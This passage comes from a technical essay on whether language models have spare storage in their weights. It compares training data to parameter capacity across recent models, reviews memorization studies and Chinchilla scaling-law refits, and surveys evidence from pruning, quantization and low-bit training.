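| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 748 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 60 | 2,800 | 43 |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,500 | 81 |
| *Arcee Trinity*, Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 385 | 3,300 | 280 |
| *Arcee Trinity*, Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 1,670 | 10,000 | 1,200 |

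The training tokens for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash include images, for which the figure of 2.6 bits per token may be far off. Its parameter count also includes 196 billion in Engram, a set of embedding tables that serve as extra memory and that the model reads only sparsely. Without those parameters, R would be 59.

None of these models can store all the information in its training data, but the shortage hasn't grown steadily since Chinchilla. Kimi K2, A.X K1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are back at about Chinchilla's ratio of training data to storage, because extra experts add parameters without much more computation per token. The smallest models have the highest ratios, since developers train them on nearly as much text as the large ones.

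Counting total parameters probably understates the shortage. The six largest models in the table use between 2% and 6% of their parameters on each token, compared with 8.8% in Allen-Zhu and Li's network, and storage per parameter may well fall further as that share shrinks. DeepSeek also stores the weights of its V4 models' routed experts (the ones the network chooses between) in 4 bits each. If all 1.6 trillion parameters of the Pro model were 4-bit numbers, they could hold at most 6.4 trillion bits under any training method. The training text contains about 86 trillion bits at the illustrative h, so R would still be 13 even if every bit of storage were used.

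In 2026, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2 released a successor, K3, which it announced as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). On the illustrative values, those weights could hold the information in 3.9 trillion tokens, a quarter of what K2 trained on. So even the largest open model would be short of storage if it trained on roughly as much text as K2.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter or token counts for their leading models, so outsiders can't calculate R for these models and can only estimate their sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), for example, estimates a model's size from the facts it recalls.

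### What models can still store word for word

Morris and colleagues provide evidence that the ratio of data to capacity matters in trained models. They tried to tell whether a given sequence had been in a network's training set by checking whether the network's loss on it was unusually low. A score of 0.5 on their scale is no better than guessing. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and ordinary web text. If their dataset sizes count sequences of 64 tokens, the length they used elsewhere for text, the results line up with R like this:

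| Tokens per parameter | R | Score with 124 million parameters | Score with 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 5.1 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

With more capacity than data, the networks revealed almost every training sequence. When there was five times more data than capacity, an average sequence left hardly any trace in either network, even though one was over twelve times the size of the other.

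The team also gave networks the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether they would complete it exactly. Networks trained on very small sets completed every training sequence. Those trained on large sets completed training sequences no more often than unseen ones, and the sequences they did complete were easy to predict. The test required careful removal of duplicates, because cutting the text to 64 tokens turned 1–2% of the sequences into copies of one another.

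Real training sets contain many copies, and the results for them are very different. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) cut books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Even the largest models had memorized little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. For 42% of the Harry Potter novel, its chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens was at least one half. Encoding those 50 tokens with the model therefore takes at most 1 bit, compared with 130 bits for a reference model at 2.6 bits per token.

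Llama 3.1 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives an R of around 155. It could still store the novel, which has about 77,000 words, or roughly 100,000 tokens. At the illustrative values, the novel takes 260,000 bits, or about 72,000 parameters, which is one millionth of the model. As with the modular-addition table, a shortage of capacity for the whole training set doesn't rule out storing one particular item.

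The same study suggests that R is a poor guide to how much a model memorizes word for word. Meta's first Llama model of similar size had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its R was about 16. By the same measure, it memorized only 4.4% of the Harry Potter novel. The later model memorized nearly ten times as much of the book, even though its R was ten times higher, probably because its training set contained many more copies of the book or quotations from it.

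### Too little room, or too few exposures?

If R is above 1, a model can't store all of its training text, but limited capacity may not be the reason it doesn't. Most web text appears only once or a few times in training, far less often than the data in the capacity experiments.

GPT-3 is the clearest example, since it had nearly enough capacity for its training text. Most of its web pages appeared at most once in training, so they can't have come close to filling its weights. Doubling its parameters would have lowered R to 0.6 but would probably have made little difference to this.

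The same doubt applies to the scores in the table above. In a training run of fixed length, each sequence appears fewer times when the dataset is larger, so its traces could fade even in a network with spare capacity. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models memorize more of the same training data, and that all models memorize more of the passages that occur more often. The smaller models may have run out of capacity, or the larger ones may learn more from each exposure, and comparing sizes can't separate these explanations.

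A fact can get many more exposures than any one sentence that states it, because different pages word it differently. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might give a model 1,000 exposures to the capital of the United States, and one pass through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, might give it a million.

If a passage never comes up again, having stored it can't lower the loss on any later text. Each step of gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit the current passage, but later steps tend to overwrite whatever later text doesn't reinforce. Training in a single pass through the data therefore favors general patterns even if the network has unlimited room, because those patterns help with text it hasn't seen yet.

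Recurring information, such as common facts, stock phrases, grammar and methods of calculation, is what competes for space in the weights. D × h mostly measures one-off wording, so R can be enormous even when the recurring information fits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. The recurring information in 15 trillion tokens of web pages, code and books must be far greater than that, but R doesn't measure it. If the weights can't hold it all, a larger model trained on the same text should have a lower loss.

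## What does the parameter term in a scaling law show?

Many teams have trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and recorded the loss of each. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such results. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla. It predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

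Each of the three terms is an amount of loss in nats per token.

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. People often take it for the randomness of language itself, since no model can know which of several good words a writer will pick.
- A/N^α, the parameter term, is the extra loss from having only N parameters.
- B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from having trained on only D tokens.

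The parameter term, A/N^α, is the amount the loss would fall if the model grew from N parameters without limit while the amount of training data, D, stayed fixed. It therefore estimates how short of parameters the model is, in the sense of how much adding more would still lower the loss.

### The constants

The five constants come from fitting, and the original fit was wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs from a published scatter plot. Each point's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. The team found that the original constants fit these runs badly. One of Hoffmann's co-authors later confirmed that this was because the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early.

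| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The recommended ratio under the refit is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. Their published constants imply about 70.

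With α at 0.3478, doubling the number of parameters cuts the parameter term by only 21%. Halving it takes 7.3 times as many parameters.

### Worked examples

Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. For a model with these figures, raising 8 billion to the power 0.3478 gives about 2,780, so the parameter term is 482/2,780, or 0.17 nats. Raising 15 trillion to the power 0.3658 gives about 66,000, so the data term is 2,085/66,000, or 0.03 nats. By this estimate, unlimited parameters would lower the loss over five times as much as unlimited text. Doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.037 nats, and doubling the text by 0.007.

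The table repeats the calculation for other models. The last two rows describe a single mixture-of-experts network about the size of Kimi K2, with 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active per token. R is again the ratio of information in the training text to storage capacity, at the illustrative values.

| Model | Parameters counted | Training tokens | R | Parameter term | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
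| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,350 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mixture-of-experts, all parameters | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 11 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mixture-of-experts, active parameters only | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

R and the parameter term can rank models in opposite orders. Gopher had room for its entire training text, while the mixture-of-experts network has room for only an eleventh of its text. Yet Gopher's parameter term is larger, if all of the other network's parameters count. This happens because the parameter term, A/N^α, doesn't contain D. Under this law, a model with 8 billion parameters has the same parameter term whether it trains on 15 trillion tokens or on 1 billion, which it could store about eleven times over. So the parameter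 term can't measure whether the training data fit in the weights.

All of these figures are extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so 1 trillion parameters is about 60 times their largest model and 15 trillion tokens is 30 times their largest token count. The runs also used different text and a different tokenizer from Llama's. The standard error of E alone, 0.03 nats, is as large as some of the terms in the table. The parameter term of 0.17 for the 8-billion-parameter model is more reliable than most of the figures, since the original constants give 0.18, but they give a data term of 0.07 for the same model, more than double the refit's figure.

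### What counts as a parameter?

For the mixture-of-experts network, the parameter term more than triples if we count only active parameters instead of all of them. We can't tell from the law which count is right, because its constants come from dense networks, which use every parameter on every token. The true value of the term is probably between the two.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, examined how wrong parameter counts affect the fit, after noticing that Hoffmann and colleagues' published counts differ by up to 15% from those implied by the models' layer sizes. The discrepancy made little difference. If every count is wrong by the same factor, A changes to compensate and the predictions stay the same. A law fitted to mixture-of-experts networks that all activate the same share of their parameters would therefore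 work equally well whether it counted total or active parameters.

Adding a fixed number to every parameter count distorts the fit more, because it changes the counts of small models by a large percentage and those of large models hardly at all. When the team went from subtracting about 40 million parameters to adding about 40 million, with a smallest model of 42 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90. That change in E is almost twice the 0.17 nats in the example above. Including or excluding the embedding table changes the counts in a similar way. In an earlier analysis that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, including it raised α from 0.135 to 0.366.

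### Telling a shortage of parameters from a shortage of text

Suppose a developer trains models of many sizes, always on 20 tokens per parameter. D is then 20N, and the data term also becomes a power of N. With the refit's constants, the law turns into

L = 1.8172 + 482/N^0.3478 + 697/N^0.3658.

The two exponents differ by less than their standard errors. In real, noisy results, the two terms would look like a single term of about 1,200 divided by a power of N, and attributing the whole term to parameters would fit the results nearly as well as attributing it to text.

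In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved that this problem affects four common scaling laws and gets worse as the exponents get closer together. They also trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters. Fits to runs that varied N and D independently predicted the loss of held-out models better than fits to runs at fixed ratios of D to N in 97.3% of comparisons.

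Their remedy is to train across a wide enough range of token-to-parameter ratios, and they worked out how wide it has to be. Of 24 published sets of runs, 13 failed their test, most by less than a factor of four. A miss of that size leaves the split between parameters and text uncertain but doesn't make the fit useless. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs passed. Their ratios went from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, so they contain evidence for a separate parameter term. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than five times the top of that range.

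### Parameters are worth more when there is more text

The law also assumes that an extra parameter lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling*. They used neighbouring runs in a public collection of 404 training runs to estimate how fast the loss falls as N rises, without assuming any formula. They estimate that an extra parameter lowers the loss about 35% more when the model trains on ten times as much text.

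We would expect this if more text gives a model more information worth storing. It would also happen if larger networks learn more from each token, so it doesn't show that the smaller networks lack room.

To allow for the interaction, the team added one constant, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the ordinary law. The team found k to be between 0.31 and 0.45, both in the public runs and in 134 runs of its own. The improvement was largest for three of the team's runs, with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters, that were well outside the fitted range. For those three, the ordinary law's predictions of loss were off by 5.2% on average, and the new law's by 0.7%. The ordinary law's errors grew towards the corners of the grid, where models had either very little text for their size or a great deal. Llama 3 8B belongs with the models that had a great deal.

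The pattern isn't universal. When the team held out the public runs that used the most compute at each ratio, the ordinary law's error was largest near the compute-optimal ratio, at 3.5%, compared with 1.5% for models trained on little text and 1.9% for overtrained ones. On Hoffmann and colleagues' own data, k was 0.77 and the extra constant hardly helped. Videau and colleagues think part of the difference comes from how each team set the learning rate and batch size.

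The new formula makes the parameter term much harder to estimate. On the team's own runs, E drops from 1.75 under the ordinary law to 1.14, which leaves far more loss for parameters and text to remove. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, unlimited parameters would lower the loss by about 0.2 nats with the constants that Videau and colleagues report for the ordinary law, and by nearly 0.4 with their constants for the new one. Both sets of constants describe the same runs. The team explains that none of the runs came close to the point where the loss stops falling, so the results determine the total loss but not how much of it is permanent.

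### Equally good fits, different forecasts

Even with the ordinary law, very different constants can fit the same runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the law separately to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3. They did this in the usual way, starting a search from 3,125 combinations of constants and keeping the best result. They then looked for other constants that fit the runs at least as well but gave the highest or lowest forecast for a model trained with 300 times more compute.

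The extreme forecasts of how much compute a developer would need to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei picked these fits for being extreme, so the range is little guide to how wrong a typical forecast is. The gap is also partly due to the usual search, which stopped at fits where the mismatch between formula and runs was 2% to 180% above the smallest possible.

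However, a better search doesn't always remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, two fits of a simpler three-constant law were provably within 1% of the smallest possible mismatch, but their forecasts still differed by a factor of 75. The same proof was impractical for the five-constant law.

Some developers avoid fitting the whole formula. They train models of several sizes on the same compute budget, fit a parabola to the losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this method is also biased, because the true curve isn't a parabola. On Meta's runs for Llama 3, it gave an ideal number of training tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the law did, and therefore too small a model.

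I trust the direction of the parameter term much more than its size. Larger models did better in the runs, regardless of which formula is fitted to them. Both of Videau and colleagues' fits also imply that a heavily overtrained 8-billion-parameter model has more to gain from extra parameters than from extra text. But in both formulas the predicted loss can only fall as N grows, so neither could show a point at which extra parameters stop helping.

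### What could produce the term

Theorists have several explanations for why the loss falls as a power of N, and these differ on what a model would have stored in the parameters it lacks.

One possibility is that the network approximates a smooth function, and more parameters make the approximation finer, much as a curve can be drawn more accurately with more and shorter straight lines. If the data vary in d independent directions and the network divides them into N pieces, each piece is about N^(−1/d) wide. The error of a straight piece grows with the square of its width, and for small errors the loss grows with the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), and an exponent of 0.35 would correspond to data that vary in 11 or 12 directions. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues developed an explanation of this kind in *Explaining neural scaling laws* (2024). On this view the network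 has no list of items to store, and more parameters can always add finer detail.

*The quantization model of neural scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from separate skills, a few common and most rare. Suppose that the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.35), that every skill takes the same number of parameters, and that the network learns the most common ones first. A network with room for n skills lacks all the rarer ones, whose total frequency is proportional to n^(−0.35). This gives the same curve as before, but now the weights are full and each new parameter helps to hold one more skill. The skill could be an algorithm, a fact or a stock phrase.

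A third explanation is that the network's layers are too narrow. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a very simple language model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. With a vocabulary of V words, the complete solution is a table with V × V entries, one for each pair of words. To create a bottleneck, they gave each word a fixed, random list of w numbers and let the model learn only the w × V weights that turn this list into predictions. They then calculated how much worse the predictions would be with the best possible weights than with the full table.

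How the extra loss falls as the model widens depends on how unevenly words occur. In Zipf's law, the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to i^(−s). If s is above 1, the extra loss falls with width w as w^(−(s−1)), a power law like the parameter term. If s is exactly 1, each doubling of w removes the same amount of loss. If s is below 1 and the vocabulary size V is large, widening the model hardly helps until w is a sizeable fraction of V. The two measured collections of real text had s of about 0.94, so the pure power law doesn't apply to them, although the theory's predictions for the loss matched experiments on both. Unlike a real transformer, the model uses random word lists that never change and measures squared error rather than surprise.

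Its simplicity is useful for the compression argument all the same. This model can't learn an algorithm, whatever its size. When it is short of parameters, it stores a blurred version of the table, in which rare words suffer most. So the loss can fall smoothly as parameters are added, even as a power law, in a system that contains nothing but a lookup table. (Another proposed cause of the parameter term is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions.)

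### What a freed parameter is worth

The parameter term shows how much the loss could fall if a few parameters were freed for other uses, a number the compression argument depends on.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the refit implies that 1% more parameters would lower the loss by about 0.0006 nats per token. The modulo-113 table takes up about 24,000 parameters at the illustrative capacity. If freed parameters are as useful as added ones, replacing the table with a rule that took almost no room would lower the loss by at most 0.00000018 nats, roughly one part in eleven million.

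Guessing a modular sum adds 4.7 nats of loss, so by the same estimate, the table is worth storing if such a sum appears more than once in about 26 million tokens. At that rate, 15 trillion training tokens would contain about 575,000 sums, or 45 for each entry in the table. That is fewer than the 100 exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored only half of what they could hold, so the model might fail to learn the table because it sees too few examples, not because it lacks capacity.

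Replacing one table would therefore lower the loss very little, but a general method that replaced thousands would lower it more. About 3,300 tables of this size would take up 1% of the model's weights, and replacing them all would lower the loss by 0.0006 nats. Even then, the loss would fall only after training had put the freed parameters to another use, whereas gradient descent follows immediate improvements.

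The size of the parameter term also depends on the training recipe. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 DeepSeek study which found that better text shifts the compute-optimal balance towards larger models and fewer tokens. Developers have also kept matching older models with much smaller ones, and training on repeated text needs a different formula. The parameter term therefore describes how much a model of a given size falls short under a particular team's training recipe.

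The parameter term also doesn't show what kind of thing the extra parameters hold. Videau and colleagues measured loss on text they had kept out of training, so storing training passages word for word would have helped little. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the refit implies that one more parameter would shorten the code for 15 trillion tokens of new text by about 160 bits. A 16-bit parameter can't hold 160 bits, so whatever it adds must be useful many times over. Both an algorithm and a simple fact, such as the name of a capital city, would meet that condition.

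A model can also be short of parameters at the margin when its weights are far from full. Allen-Zhu and Li's briefly trained networks used only half of their capacity, yet larger ones would have learned more facts, so a scaling law fitted to those runs would still have had a parameter term.

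## Do quantization and pruning reveal unused room in the weights?

Quantization and pruning test whether a model is saturated, meaning that it needs all the weights it has, whereas the parameter term is about weights it lacks. Quantization rounds every weight so that it takes fewer bits. Pruning removes weights, either one at a time by setting them to zero or in blocks such as whole layers.

A model that works as well with a quarter of its bits or half of its weights seems to have had unused room, but this depends on how many bits the compression actually removes. If the model fails after compression, that doesn't necessarily mean it was saturated.

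### How many bits does compression take away?

Many open models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (roughly, the number's order of magnitude) and seven for the remaining digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and some of these are much more common than others. The eight exponent bits therefore carry about 2.6 bits of information. A lossless code, like the one in a zip file, can shrink such weights to about 11 bits each without changing the model.

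Most of those 11 bits probably have nothing to do with the training data, because an untrained network with random weights takes about as many bits to write down. Morris and colleagues' networks stored only about 3.5 bits of data per 16-bit parameter. That much data could in principle fit into 4-bit weights, so quantizing from 16 bits to 4 may remove none of it.

Pruning removes less than it seems to, because the pattern of missing weights also carries information. If a fraction s of the weights is gone and each of the others takes b bits, the network can hold at most

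H(s) + (1 − s) · b

bits per original weight, where H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) is the cost of recording which weights are missing. This cost is highest, at 1 bit, when half of them are.

| Compression | Most bits left per original weight |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Half the weights removed, the rest at 16 bits | 9 |
| All weights at 4 bits | 4 |
| 80% of weights removed, the rest at 16 bits | 3.9 |
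| Half the weights removed, the rest at 4 bits | 3 |
| All weights at 3 bits | 3 |
| Two of every four weights removed, the rest at 4 bits | 2.6 |
| Three possible values per weight | 1.6 |

A network that really holds 3.6 bits of information per parameter must lose some of it only in the last four rows, and one that holds 2 bits must do so only in the last row.

In practice, a full network may lose data much sooner, because compression methods don't repack what the weights hold. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks held 2 bits per parameter and lost most of that when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. A language model that loses little from the same rounding may therefore have more unused room than we can prove with this arithmetic.

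### Removing single weights

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, removed half of the weights from models in Meta's OPT family without retraining them. Their method works through one layer at a time, using 128 passages of sample text, and tries to keep the layer's output the same. The error from removing a weight w is

w² / [H⁻¹],

where [H⁻¹] is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of a matrix H, which records how the layer's inputs vary together. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, the method can remove the weight on one and adjust the weight on the other to make up for it. Even a large weight may then be cheap to remove.

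They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so a perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 8 equally likely tokens.

| OPT model | Perplexity before | Perplexity with half the weights removed | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.66 | 36.85 | +0.29 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.62 | 17.46 | +0.18 |
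| 6.7 billion | 10.86 | 11.55 | +0.06 |
| 30 billion | 9.56 | 9.79 | +0.02 |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 8.21 | −0.02 |

The largest model did slightly better on this test after pruning removed tens of billions of its weights. That alone doesn't show that the model had spare storage, because the pruned model could still take up 9 bits per original weight, which is more than enough to hold 3.6. But Frantar and Alistarh also rounded the remaining weights to 4 bits, which leaves at most about 3 bits per original weight, and perplexity was still only 8.29. So the model can't have been using 3.6 bits per parameter for anything that matters to its predictions on these articles. This fits with how little text developers used to train models of this size at the time. GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

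Frantar and Alistarh speculate that large models are easier to prune because they are overparameterized. But the OPT models they tested were all trained on roughly the same amount of text, so the larger ones also had far fewer tokens per parameter. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of having less training data per parameter.

A failed compression proves little about whether a model has unused room, because the method may have been poor. Removing the smallest half of a 175-billion-parameter model's weights, without adjusting the others, raised its perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000. Someone who had tried only this method might have concluded that the model was saturated. A successful compression is more informative, because it puts an upper limit on how much of the weights the model needs for whatever was tested.

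### Removing whole layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which it passes on to the next layer:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ)).

If f(x(ℓ)) is small compared with the total, skipping the layer should make little difference. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for the block of layers that changed the direction of this total the least. They removed that block, then briefly trained the shortened model on at most 328 million tokens of web text to reduce the mismatch between the layers on either side of the cut.

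Scores on the MMLU exam questions stayed nearly flat until the researchers had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. Beyond these points, scores quickly fell to the level of guessing.

Deleting a layer destroys whatever only that layer held, so this result is more direct evidence of unused room than a model's surviving 4-bit rounding. The missing layers can't have held much that the models needed for those exam questions. But the models did use those layers, since the loss on web text rose steadily with every layer removed, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 immediately got worse at school mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

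Gromov and colleagues suggest that current training methods may not make proper use of the deeper layers. If so, the architecture leaves some parameters nearly unused, even in a model that would benefit from more capacity. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) offers some support for this. It calculates an effective depth for each of eight models from the state that builds up across their layers. Models with a low effective depth for their number of layers could lose more layers before their predictions got much worse. The paper calls this result suggestive, and the result is less robust when the layers a model can lose are measured as a share of its total.

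### Does more training fill the weights?

If training gradually fills the weights, compression should do more damage to models that have seen more text. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this pattern. They trained networks with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, for up to about 870 tokens per parameter. They then rounded the weights with GPTQ, a method that adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to make up for the errors so far. The rise in loss followed

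damage = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/γ),

where P is the number of bits per weight and C, a, b and γ are fitted constants. The exponents a and b came out similar, so damage depends mostly on tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as bits are removed. In the most overtrained networks, extra training text even made the rounded model worse, although the original kept improving. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data may compress more information into its weights, so that disturbing them does more harm.

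Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, rounded more than 1,500 checkpoints, or saved copies, of the Pythia models, taken at various stages of training. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters and had seen up to 206 billion tokens. The fitted law was

damage = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967).

The team proposed using this damage to gauge how fully trained a model is. It predicted that rounding a model with 7 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens to 4 bits would raise its loss by 0.4 nats. That is more than twice the 0.17 nats by which unlimited parameters would lower the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. But the prediction is a big extrapolation, to 63 times as many tokens as any of the checkpoints were trained on.

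The law also fits poorly with the idea that damage measures how full the weights are. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text has the same ratio of data to storage, but the law predicts twice the damage. Ouyang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve storage. Early in training, the weights change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, so the network has to work despite large variations. Later they hardly move, and rounding can push them well outside the range they have recently covered.

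### The learning-rate explanation

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training so the network can settle. In many runs it falls gradually along a cosine curve throughout training, so later checkpoints have been trained on more text and have reached a lower learning rate.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) tried to separate the effect of longer training from that of a falling learning rate. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was especially informative because its developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens before lowering it. Damage from 4-bit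 rounding rose quickly at the very start, then stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens. Under Ouyang and colleagues' law, it would have more than tripled between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens. Damage rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

In a controlled experiment, the team trained a 160-million-parameter network at a constant learning rate, then lowered the rate to finish training at various points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens. The finished networks all suffered similar damage. The team then repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the cosine schedule, damage grew with the amount of text, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, damage stayed level for the 160-million-parameter network and grew more slowly than under the cosine schedule for a 70-million-parameter one. A shortage of room would show up first in the smaller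 network, so the experiment doesn't rule out some effect from a shortage.

The learning rate could matter because it affects how sharply the loss curves around the final weights. If rounding moves the weights by small random amounts with mean square ε², the loss rises by roughly

½ · tr(H) · ε².

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace, tr(H), measures total curvature. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that this trace stays level while the learning rate is constant and rises steeply as the rate falls, much as the damage does.

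The formula also roughly predicts the effect of removing a bit. Four bits can encode 16 evenly spaced values, which have 15 gaps between them, while three bits can encode 8 values, which have 7 gaps. Going from 4 bits to 3 therefore makes the gaps 2.1 times wider and the squared error 4.6 times larger, close to the factor of 4.9 given by Ouyang and colleagues' law. We would expect small errors on a curved surface to have this effect whether or not the weights are full.

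Curvature does have some connection to information. Weights on a flat part of the loss surface can be stored coarsely without harming the model, whereas weights on a sharply curved part must be more precise, so a network in a sharp minimum may hold more detail in its weights. But some of this precision seems avoidable, which is a problem for the saturation argument. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' runs, networks trained with a higher learning rate reached a similar loss but suffered less from rounding. Averaging checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate gave a network that was worse at full precision than those trained with a decaying rate, but better at 3 bits. These networks made about equally good predictions with weights that needed different amounts of precision, so damage from rounding doesn't show how many bits the predictions require.

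The benefit of averaging may be smaller in practice. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) found that, in a model with 500 million parameters, averaging reduced the extra loss by up to 10% with simple rounding but by no more than 2% with GPTQ.

Outliers can also cause damage that has little to do with how much the weights hold. Quantization methods commonly divide the weights into groups of about 128 and space the available values evenly over each group's range. If all the weights in a group lie between −1 and 1, the 4-bit values are 0.13 apart. A single weight of 10 would stretch a symmetrical grid to span −10 to 10, with values 1.33 apart, and every other weight in the group would round to 0.67 or −0.67. Many methods treat such outliers separately. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, reduces damage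 at a similar loss, though less than a higher learning rate does.

### Training with few bits from the start

A network that uses coarse weights throughout training can adapt to them, so it gives a fairer test of how many bits it needs. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks this way, at 3 to 12 bits. They found that lower precision acts like a smaller number of parameters:

effective N = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ)).

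Each extra bit of precision adds less than the one before. "Scaling Laws for Precision" estimated that training at 7 to 8 bits makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute, and that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger to reach the same loss.

Later results at 4 bits have been better than this suggested. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens using NVIDIA's 4-bit number format. Throughout training, its loss stayed close to that of a model trained with 8-bit numbers, and its benchmark scores were similar. The model was heavily trained, with over 800 tokens per parameter. At 2.6 bits per token, its training text held about 540 times as much information as 12 billion 4-bit weights could hold in theory.

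The second four bits were therefore mostly unnecessary for this model. But 4 bits is still slightly more than the illustrative 3.6, so the weights could still be full. Much larger runs may also behave differently. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared training recipes on medium-sized models and left larger production runs as an open question.

Ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1 times a scale factor, are a harder test because they hold at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits each. That is less than the capacity per weight measured in any of the better-trained capacity experiments. Ouyang and colleagues trained ternary networks with 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters alongside 16-bit versions. The ternary networks kept up at first, but the smaller one later fell behind, and after more training so did the larger one. This is better evidence of a storage limit than the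 damage caused by rounding a trained network's weights, because these networks adapted to coarse weights from the start.

But coarse weights can also make a network harder to train. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) divides the extra loss into a capacity gap, which comes from having fewer functions to choose from, and an optimization gap, which comes from less accurate training updates. Part of the optimization gap shrinks with more training steps, but another part depends on the rounding error and may persist. If a ternary network has a higher loss than a full-precision one, either gap could be the cause.

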